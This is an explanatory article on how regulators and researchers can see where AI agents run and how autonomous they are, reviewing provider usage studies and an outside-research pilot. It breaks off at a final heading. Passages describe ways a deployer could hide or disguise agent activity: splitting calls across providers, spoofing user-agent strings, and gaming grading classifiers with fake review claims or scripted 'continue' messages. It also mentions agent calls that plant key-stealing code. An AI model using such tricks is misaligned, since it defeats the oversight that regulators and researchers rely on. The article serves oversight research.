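# How regulators and researchers can see where software AI agents are running

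## Why a running software agent is hard to see

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. An agent can buy a train ticket, for example, while a chatbot only answers questions about train times. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists agents that process refunds, screen job applications, write code and manage infrastructure.

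A software agent is a program that exchanges messages with other programs, and it needs no premises, licence plate or visible machine. Its owner can start a thousand copies in the morning and delete them by evening. Nobody holds a list of the agents now running, so regulators and researchers have to work from records that companies keep for other reasons, mostly billing, debugging and fraud control.

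*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for wanting to know where agents are running. An agent that works without a person in the loop can take many consequential steps before anyone notices. Some harms are visible only in aggregate. One company's biased hiring agent may seem to have made a run of odd decisions, and only someone who can see how companies in general use agents for hiring can spot the pattern. Agents built on the same model may also share its faults and fail together.

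### One purchase and the records it leaves

A kitchenware retailer might use an agent to restock its shelves. Each night the agent would check the stock list and, when kettles run low, open a supplier's website, compare prices, place an order and pay. The finance agents described in *AI Agents Under EU Law* do similarly routine work. They read invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger the payment.

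The retailer does not own the model. Its software sends requests to the model provider, the company that runs the model, through an API, an interface between programs. Each request contains the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either plain text or a tool call, a request to use one tool, for example to open a page or make a payment. The model cannot open the page itself, so the retailer's software opens it and sends the text back to the provider in the next request. This repeats until the order has gone through.

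The model provider receives most of the information about a run as it happens, including the account, the time, the tools available and the tools the model called. But when the payment tool returns the word "paid", the provider cannot check whether money moved or whether the whole run was a test on dummy data. If one of the retailer's buyers approved the order by clicking a button, that click may never appear in the conversation the provider receives. The provider also may not keep what it receives. Business customers often don't want their data recorded, and Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies already offered access on those terms, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours at the time.

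An agent may reach its model through a router, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models and sends its customer one bill. The router has a record of which account used which model, how much text went each way and what that cost, while the model's provider may see only the router as its customer. If the agent's own software runs on a rented cloud machine, the cloud company has a record of hours, processor use and network traffic, but it cannot readily use that record to tell a purchasing agent from a payroll program.

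The retailer is the deployer, meaning the firm or person that builds or runs an agent on top of a model. It can keep the best record of the agent's work, covering the goal, every step, every tool's output, and who approved what. Whether that record exists depends on how someone configured the logging, and outsiders can see it only if the retailer lets them.

The agent checks stock levels with a small tool that a third company wrote. If the tool runs on the retailer's computer, its maker may know only that somebody downloaded it. If the maker hosts the tool, it can log every call to the tool but nothing else the agent does, so the maker sees a query about kettles but not the purchase that followed.

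To the supplier's website, the agent looks like any other visitor. The web server records an internet address, the time, the pages fetched and a user-agent string, which is a name for the browser or bot that its operator can set to anything. Chan's summary of the paper *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that a third party might not even know it is dealing with an agent. A cryptographic signature on each request would help where agents use one. The payment firm records the card, merchant, amount and time, but these don't show whether a clerk or a program entered the card number, because both use the retailer's card.

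The person at the end of the chain never dealt with the agent. Suppose the agent misread a price and cancelled a standing order with a small pottery. The potter gets a cancellation email that doesn't mention software, so the potter has no reason to report an AI incident.

Someone who could compare all these records could reconstruct the purchase almost completely. But different companies hold them under different account names, and no common identifier links the tool call in the provider's log to the card payment.

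### The same agent on the retailer's own machine

The retailer could instead install an open-weight model on a server in its back office. Anyone can download the files of such a model and run them without the maker being able to observe them. The agent's instructions, tools and purchases would stay the same.

When the model runs on the retailer's own premises, the model provider and the router have no record of its use, because no request leaves the building. If the agent's software used to run on a rented machine and has moved there too, the cloud company's record also disappears. The site that hosts the model's files may still have a download count, but that doesn't show whether anyone ran the model or what they used it for. The retailer's own logs survive if it keeps any. The supplier's server log, the card payment and the potter's email also remain, but these records were already the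 least able to show an agent's involvement.

The location of the model affects visibility more than the location of the agent's software. A self-hosted agent, whose controlling software runs on the deployer's own machine, may still call a commercial model for every step, and then the provider sees nearly as much as before. A deployer can also split the work among several companies' models, so each provider handles a fragment too small to look like an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that a malicious user could build an agent this way to avoid the authorities.

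*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar problem with the systems that AI companies use in-house. When a product is on the open market, outsiders can learn about it even if its maker discloses nothing, because users complain, journalists write about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. The paper finds no such signals for a system that stays inside the company, and concludes that regulators cannot independently determine what exists or how the company uses it. The kettle agent is somewhat easier to see because it deals with a supplier and a bank, whereas an agent that only rearranged the retailer's own files would have no contact with outsiders.

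### What driverless cars have that agents lack

Driverless cars also act without a person at the controls, but the public record of them is far better. In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy one on a public road. The DMV announced the current rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and some provisions take effect in stages. Before deployment, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

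California DMV's adopted rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the registration card to identify the vehicle as autonomous. Once a manufacturer has a permit, it must report each quarter how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode, even if the number is zero. For privately owned cars, it can report a total without vehicle numbers. The manufacturer must amend its permit and pay $3,275 before it adds a new model, enters a new area or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. By contrast, the retailer could edit a settings file to give its agent access to a second bank account without anyone outside the company knowing.

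Under federal law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed to extend the scheme for three more years, a company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, or an air bag went off. For lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles that caused property damage, the deadline is the middle of the following month.

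Even in this system, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The federal crash counts therefore lack a denominator, so they can't be turned into rates such as crashes per million miles. If one company reports 30 crashes over ten million miles and another reports 10 over one million, the first is more than three times safer per mile, despite reporting more crashes. California's mileage reports supply the missing figure for that state, but nobody supplies an equivalent for agents, such as the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate incidents per million runs.

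The federal crash data have a second weakness that also applies to data on software agents. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed telemetry, the usage records that a system produces automatically while it runs, may report more crashes than a rival because it hears about more of them. NHTSA notes that the maker of a privately owned car with only partial automation may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. The maker of an open-weight model is in much the same position, except that nobody has to tell it anything and it has no duty to report what it learns.

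The car rules may change. Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to fight the new state regulations in court. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would override state bans on vehicles whose makers have prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the bill would create a national crash database and stop states from demanding duplicate reports.

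### Visibility as a goal, and its dangers

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They focus on agents in use, including those that an organisation runs only for itself, because tests before release cannot show what happens once users attach new tools to a model. "Deployer" usually means a firm like the retailer, but they use it for any entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, including the model provider. Much of their argument depends on whoever runs the model, because that party can already see its inputs and outputs.

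An agent identifier, one of three proposed kinds of measure, is a mark on an agent's output showing that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might be a watermark on a picture or a line of text in the header of a request to a bank. The designer has to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can read it and whether it points to one particular agent. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools, the permissions and the people responsible. If members of the public reported an agent running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the payments to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

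Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens and intervening when something looks wrong. It doesn't require storing the activity, so it is easier to reconcile with customers' privacy. But it catches only problems that a checker can recognise immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as holding any payment above a set sum until the user confirms it. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later study. Investigators need them when harm takes months to surface, and some logs would have to be kept after the agent that produced them has stopped running.

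Agents are easiest to see where a company stands between the user and the model. Chan and colleagues thought in 2024 that such companies probably handled a substantial share of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them. This argument weakens as open-weight models approach the same capability. For agents that people run themselves, they suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask for proof of monitoring, and that banks or other services could turn away agents without a trusted identifier. Neither check would do much about a small back-office agent. It is too small to show up in a search for very large deployments, and it can avoid the identifier check by operating an ordinary web page as a person would, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

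The paper rightly devotes much of its space to warnings. If agents shop, write and bank on people's behalf, a record of what agents do is close to a record of what people do, and it is easier to collect because it passes through a few companies. A handful of firms dominate the market for rented computing power, so watching their customers would come near to watching much of society. If banks and websites decide which agents to admit, users might have to take their agents from approved companies, however intrusive the logging or poor the fit, and those companies would grow stronger. Chan and colleagues would limit each party to the least data that serves its purpose, and would use totals rather than individual records where totals are enough. They suggest starting with voluntary standards and do not call for any of the measures to become law at once.

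### How many, where, and how autonomously

A figure for "agent use" can answer any of three different questions, and people often quote it as if it answered all of them.

The number of agents running depends on what one counts as an agent. If a retailer starts a fresh copy of its program every night for each of its 30 shops, one could count one agent for the program, 30 for the shops, or about 900 for the month's runs. Each run might also start sub-agents to handle part of the task, which would raise the count further, but Chan and colleagues note that no method exists for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent.

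It is also hard to say where an agent is running, because the businesses and machines involved can be in different countries. A retailer in Leeds might use an agent whose software runs on a rented machine in Dublin, with the model in Virginia and the supplier in Porto. A labour ministry would want to know which industry the agent is used in, a security agency which machine it runs on, and a court which country's law applies. An internet address gives, at best, the location of one machine.

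Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing, approving or checking its steps. Chan and colleagues make it part of their definition of an agent, as acting towards long-range goals with little human intervention. For measurement, it is better to define agents separately from autonomy, so that researchers can ask how autonomous they are. The kettle agent could wait for a buyer's approval before each payment or spend freely up to £10,000, and the supplier's server log and the card payment would look the same in both cases. The deployer holds most of the evidence on autonomy and the model provider holds some. A rise in tool calls does not prove that supervision has fallen.

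### Four tests for a source of data

Coverage is the share of all running agents that a data source could record. A provider's log covers only the agents that call its models. A source with low coverage can still show a trend if its coverage stays steady. But if retailers move to open-weight models, a provider's count can fall while the total number of agents rises. Coverage is usually an estimate, because nobody knows how many agents are running.

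Accuracy is whether the records are right about the agents they cover. This is hard to achieve even when the law requires companies to report on a standard form. Companies reporting automated-car crashes to NHTSA have labelled full automation as partial and partial as full, and some crashes appear twice. Record-keepers have much less evidence to work with for a software agent than for a car crash. Records also need to be timely. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of publicly listed agent tools, follows Coinbase's payment wallet for agents. The wallet's code appeared in public in January 2025 and the website announcement came in the middle of that year, but surveys of regulated companies had not yet picked it up.

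Sources differ in how much they expose about the people and firms behind the agents. A rival that read the retailer's full log would learn the retailer's suppliers, prices and stock levels. A monthly total would reveal almost nothing private, but it would not show why the agent cancelled the pottery's order.

Gaming a data source means changing what it records without changing what the agent does, either to hide activity or to inflate it. The retailer could hide its agent from the supplier by editing one line of text, the user-agent string, to match a common browser. Faking a card payment is much harder because money has to move. A firm whose agents keep getting blocked wants them to look like people, while a toolmaker seeking investors may want to inflate its download count to make demand look higher.

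## What a model provider can see: Anthropic's study of agent tool calls

A model provider receives a request at nearly every step an agent takes, so its logs are a natural first place to look. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied such logs to learn how much autonomy people give agents, whether they give more as they gain experience, and how much harm the agents' actions could do. It counted any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. This definition suits a provider because tool calls appear in its logs, while an agent's long-range goals may not.

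### Two samples

For breadth, the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build on Claude. For each call, they could use the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, but nothing later. The kettle-buying agent would appear in this sample as separate calls, perhaps a stock check from Tuesday and a payment from Friday, with nothing to show that the same agent made both.

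To study agents in more depth, the researchers used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic wrote the software that controls this agent, so it can link the requests in a session, time the work and see when a user intervenes. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions and receives replies.

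Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' records, so they had Claude score each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. The researchers didn't define the scores in between and relied on Claude's general judgement. They then clustered similar calls and averaged the scores in each cluster.

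Calls that retrieved patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare the risk and autonomy of different actions, and puts little weight on their absolute values. A law that applied to every agent scoring above 6 would rely on those absolute values, which are one model's judgments.

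### What Anthropic found

A turn in Claude Code runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that many new users changed the mix, since the user base doubled by mid-February, and that people came back from the holidays with narrower work tasks.

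At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from checking every step in advance to watching the work and intervening when it went wrong.

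In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps, and Anthropic suspects that experienced users, who approve fewer steps, also bring harder tasks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

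All these API percentages are shares of calls. An agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job therefore counts fifty times as much as one that makes four, so coding agents, which edit files repeatedly, weigh heavily in the averages. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it matters most for the most reassuring number, the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible. Suppose that in each run an agent makes 124 harmless calls, reading files and drafting text, and then sends one email that nobody can recall. Every run includes an irreversible act, even though only 0.8% of the agent's calls are irreversible.

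### Requests that the provider cannot join up

Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Each request contains the conversation so far, so a provider could link a simple agent's requests by looking for overlapping text. This is less reliable for the many agents that shorten or summarise their history as it grows, hand parts of a job to sub-agents that start with a blank conversation, or run dozens of copies with identical instructions at the same time. The customer's software tracks which request belongs to which job, but it doesn't need to send that information to the provider.

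Without sessions, a provider can count calls but not agents or runs, and it cannot tell how long an agent worked before a person looked at the result, so it cannot supply the missing denominator for incident rates. It may also miss harm that results from a combination of calls. For example, an agent could commit fraud by looking up a customer's address, drafting a letter and changing the bank details on an invoice, even though each step can be routine on its own.

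The problem also distorts simpler statistics. For a report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its chat service and its own API in February 2026. Claude Code breaks programming work into small API calls, and the analysis labelled each call as a distinct task. Coding's share of API traffic had grown, but the growth was spread over many task categories, so the traffic looked no more concentrated than before. If Claude Code had been redesigned to split jobs into larger pieces, the figures could have changed even though the work stayed the same.

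Anthropic also cannot determine whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. The riskiest cluster in its February study was attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys, with an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0. The company believes that many such calls were security tests. If so, the study overstates how much truly dangerous work agents do. But a real thief could also go undetected, because the thief's requests could look much like a test.

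The human-involvement figures have errors in both directions. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without that person steering anything, as when an agent moderates someone's comment. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates upper bounds, which would leave at least 27% of calls with no human in the loop. But it also says that people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, as the retailer's buyer might with each kettle order. So 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the records, and the share of calls that a person checked at some point could be higher or lower.

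To protect privacy, the study also omits clusters with too few customers or too few calls. That is sensible for describing ordinary use, but it is a serious gap for anyone looking for a single laboratory or trading firm that has given an agent far more freedom than its peers have.

### Why turn length is a weak measure of autonomy

How long an agent runs does not show whether a person directed, approved or checked its steps. The kettle agent could spend £10,000 in eight seconds without asking anyone. A coding agent could run slow tests for 40 minutes while following a programmer's line-by-line instructions.

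Turn length also changes for reasons unrelated to supervision. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and Anthropic had recently released a mode that produces text two and a half times as fast. Sub-agents working in parallel also shorten a turn, though more of the work may then go unwatched. Harder tasks and stalled programs lengthen it. In the study, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The measured turn length combines all these effects in a user base that was doubling.

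Anthropic nevertheless concludes from the trend that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each release. This is fair evidence that something besides the models was changing, such as users' confidence or the product itself, but it does not show that the extra autonomy would have been safe to grant. Anthropic also compares the 99.9th percentile, about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, while Anthropic's is the time the software ran, and Anthropic itself says that the two are not directly comparable.

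Anthropic's internal records give somewhat better support. Between August and December 2025, its staff's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better results with less intervention suggest that the staff had been supervising more than they needed to, though they are also among the most expert users of Claude Code.

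*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to log their work in public code repositories, gives different numbers for Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, though the 99.9th percentile was longer than Anthropic's, at 55 minutes. Anthropic had also reported that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat the reverse was true: Claude asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Neither study refutes the other, because turn length evidently depends a good deal on which users are measured, and SWE-chat covers early adopters willing to share their sessions, with data that run later into 2026.

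Baumann and colleagues also found that, besides interrupting, users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after roughly 46% of prompts. Much of the supervision in these sessions happened after the agent had stopped, so turn length doesn't measure it.

### Auto-approval and the change of default

Auto-approval is a closer measure of autonomy, since it records whether the user must consent before the agent acts. The rise in auto-approval with experience is harder to interpret. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, and people who disliked the results may have left long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic's Economic Index report notes this survivorship problem in its own comparison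 of new and long-standing users. Separating learning from selection would require following the same people over time.

Approval can also be a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. Still, if users press "yes" by habit, sessions with manual and automatic approval may differ less than expected.

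The same announcement has the newest figures on this behaviour. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. These figures can't be added to the earlier curve because the February study measured the rate of full auto-approval at each level of experience, while the 25% is based on the starting mode of all interactive sessions.

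On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action in place of the user. Users previously had to choose to switch off manual approval, but after the change it would be off for most users who did nothing. Anyone who extended the February series past August would therefore see a jump in auto-approval and might mistake it for a rise in users' trust.

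Anthropic's later paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines autonomy by measuring who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per prompt, and occasionally more than 100. It took about 16 per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with eight when users kept control of the execution.

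This is a better measure of who is in charge than turn length, though it still depends on what a model classifies as a decision. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity but does not yet have a way to measure. A script that starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard, for example, is more autonomous than almost anything in the sample.

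In another Economic Index report, on usage in spring 2026, Anthropic graded autonomy from 1 to 5 by how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of task. To produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, so product design seems to affect autonomy regardless of the model.

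These scores don't convert to the 1-to-10 scores from February. The later reports also don't update the figures of 73% for human involvement and 0.8% for irreversible actions. Both figures describe traffic from around the start of 2026, and agents have changed a great deal since then.

### Perplexity's browser agent

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Because it runs the browser, Perplexity can see what users ask the agent to do and which websites the agent works on. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses Perplexity's records from July 9 to October 22, 2025. All but one of its authors worked at Perplexity. The study draws on all of Comet's millions of users for general patterns of adoption, a random sample of 100,000 users for occupations, and another random sample of 100,000 agent users for the tasks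 they gave the agent.

They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as an email client. A web search did not qualify, because it fetches information without changing anything. This definition is narrower than Anthropic's, which counts the use of any tool, so the two companies could report different numbers of agents from the same traffic.

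Productivity and learning made up 57% of agentic queries. Personal use accounted for 55%, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. The five largest destinations, among them Google's document editor, email services and LinkedIn, received 43% of queries. People with access on the first day made nine times as many agentic queries as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone, and agent use per person rose steeply with national income. A provider can publish patterns like these while a survey is still collecting responses.

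The figures depend on two classifiers that make mistakes. The first decides when a request calls for the agent. In tests, about one in ten of the requests it selected did not, and it missed about one in ten that did. The second sorted the queries by topic and agreed with a checked set of 1,000 queries 89% of the time, or 81% for specific tasks. The study also excluded queries that triggered more than one browser-control session or outside call. It describes these as rare, but they may well have been among the more complicated jobs.

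A more important limitation is that Yang and colleagues left out enterprise customers, government users, people who had opted out of having their data kept for training, and everything in the browser's private mode. The 30% figure for professional use therefore covers only people working through consumer accounts, and the retailer's purchasing department would be missing if it had an enterprise contract.

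The study did not measure autonomy, and it cautions against reading the results that way because a user may break up a job outside Comet and delegate only some of the pieces. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, gives Comet the highest autonomy rating of any product it covers because the agent proceeds without further approval once it has started. That rating describes Comet's design, and a user can still supervise it closely, for example by asking it to find one email and then reading the result.

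A second Perplexity study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), did time the work. It matched sessions that opened with almost the same query in two products, the company's search service and Computer, a more independent agent. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, and search for 33 seconds. Matching the sessions removes much of the difference in what people wanted from the two products. These times are per session, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 45 seconds per turn.

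### OpenAI's count of running agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They added up the time each of a user's agents was active in a day. Four agents working side by side for half an hour count as two hours, so the total can exceed 24 hours. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex ran it for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running it for about 71 hours a day, or about three agents working around the clock.

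This method fixes one fault of turn length, because parallel work now raises the figure. But it introduces another by counting pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for its user to return could be recorded as working.

The researchers also counted how many agents each person ran at once. In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of outside users never ran two at the same time, while 28.6% of OpenAI's own users ran five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and plenty of training, and the researchers say they are not typical. The figures for outside users are the useful ones for a regulator, and they suggest that in mid-2026 most people who used Codex still ran one agent at a time.

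In December 2025, 2.1% of active individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those times from the text of the requests, in a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts that had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The figure counts anyone who sent at least one such request during the month, so it would rise somewhat if people merely used Codex more often. It also covers only what people asked for, not whether they checked the result.

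Johnston and colleagues report that in the same week of June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, and so did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, which the paper treats as the conversational product. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, so ChatGPT may well have accounted for more tool use in total. A count of "agent users" based on product name would leave out ChatGPT and miss much of what Anthropic's definition includes.

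Like Anthropic's session studies, the running-time figures exclude batch scripts. Both companies have measured how autonomous agents are mostly where a person is present.

### What escapes the logs, and who decides what is published

The February study can cover only agents that use Claude, and even some of those are hard for Anthropic to count. Customers can also get Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, but the API figures in Anthropic's report on spring usage include only traffic that goes directly through the company. If the retailer moved its kettle agent to Amazon's service to get a single bill, the agent would drop out of those figures even if it bought as many kettles as before. Many such moves could look like a decline in agents.

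Splitting work between providers also leaves gaps in each provider's log. Firms split work to save money as well as to hide, so a provider cannot treat an incomplete log as a sign of bad intent.

Shared and resold accounts make the count of customers inaccurate. Ten colleagues with one login would look like a single person who gained experience very quickly, which would distort the curve relating auto-approval to experience. If a reseller put 500 small shops behind one account and the provider counted them as one customer, a kind of work that all 500 do could fall below the minimum for publication. A firm with several accounts would create the opposite error, because it would be counted as several customers.

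Some customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping their data, a limit Chan and colleagues also noted for cloud companies. The provider can still count these customers' requests for billing, but it cannot have a model grade the text later. These customers are probably unrepresentative, because hospitals, banks and government departments have the most reason to insist on such terms. Their agents are also among those a regulator would most want to know about.

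A deployer could also game the grading, because a classifier grades only the text. If the law regulated supervised agents less strictly, the retailer could add a sentence to its instructions saying that a manager reviews every order. A small script could send the word "continue" every few minutes, breaking one long unsupervised run into short turns that appear to have a person between them. Deployers have little to gain from such tricks now, since the providers publish only totals, but they would have more to gain once a score had legal consequences.

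Providers have more influence over the numbers than their customers do. Anthropic says its data exist because it chose to build the means of collecting them, and it also chose which measures to publish. OpenAI's paper reports that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in five months but gives the growth only in relative terms, so readers cannot tell whether that means half a million people or many millions. All six of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI or were paid by it.

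Anthropic ends its study by advising policymakers not to require a person to approve every action an agent takes. The 97% approval rate gives some support to that advice, which is also convenient for a company that sells agents. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a different grader, given the same million tool calls, would also have found a human in the loop 73% of the time.

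## Opening provider data to outside researchers without exposing users

A provider's logs hold people's medical questions, business plans and passwords, so handing them over to let outsiders check its figures would expose users. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 26, 2026) describes a pilot with more limited access, in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude without reading any of them. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes no outside researchers had previously published independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

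### The terms of the pilot

Stanford and Oxford studied the chat service Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. All the conversations took place in April and May 2026. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

Each group chose its own questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and paid for it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the contracts let the company review the research only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed Anthropic. These terms are fairly generous, although "accuracy" and "confidential information" could cover a lot in a dispute. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the groups'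 descriptions of its method. It also picked the partners, all of which it already knew, and its research team had the final say over what data to share.

The groups received descriptions of categories of conversation, with the number of conversations in each. Anthropic's staff read every description first, and edited or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They left in most descriptions of what users had tried to do. The changes affected 1.9% of Stanford's categories, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. The affected categories covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. These percentages exclude anything the software had already discarded because too few people did it. Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why.

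The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that over half involved giving Claude a task that affects others or is hard to undo. In its February study, Anthropic had judged only 0.8% of tool calls irreversible. Both results can be right, because the first counts conversations and the second counts single tool calls, and a task can affect others without being irreversible.

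Poorly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could open a conversation to check whether Claude had categorized it correctly. A researcher might ask what kind of advice each user wanted, and Claude would answer for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running, where Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because people read sitting down. A question about what an agent did without permission would have the same fault if it didn't allow the answer "nothing".

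The software's labels also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it was. Its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns researchers not to use these labels to estimate how common a harm is.

Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks to fix wording errors. The outside groups couldn't do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked on it gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the prompt was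 badly phrased.

The reviews made the pilot slow. Lawyers and privacy staff checked each study before it ran, other staff read all the output afterwards, and the groups then had about 60 days for analysis. The partnerships began in February, and Oxford and METR were still finishing their write-ups when Anthropic announced the results in late August. A regulator could not get a new figure every month this way. Computing is cheap, and in 2024 Anthropic's researchers put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. The constraint is staff time, which Anthropic says will make the programme hard to expand.

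In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate what AI companies publish about usage. The pilot partly addresses that complaint because outsiders chose the questions and drew the conclusions. But Anthropic selected the samples and ran the software, and the outsiders had to trust that it had done so correctly.

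### How Anthropic Insights works

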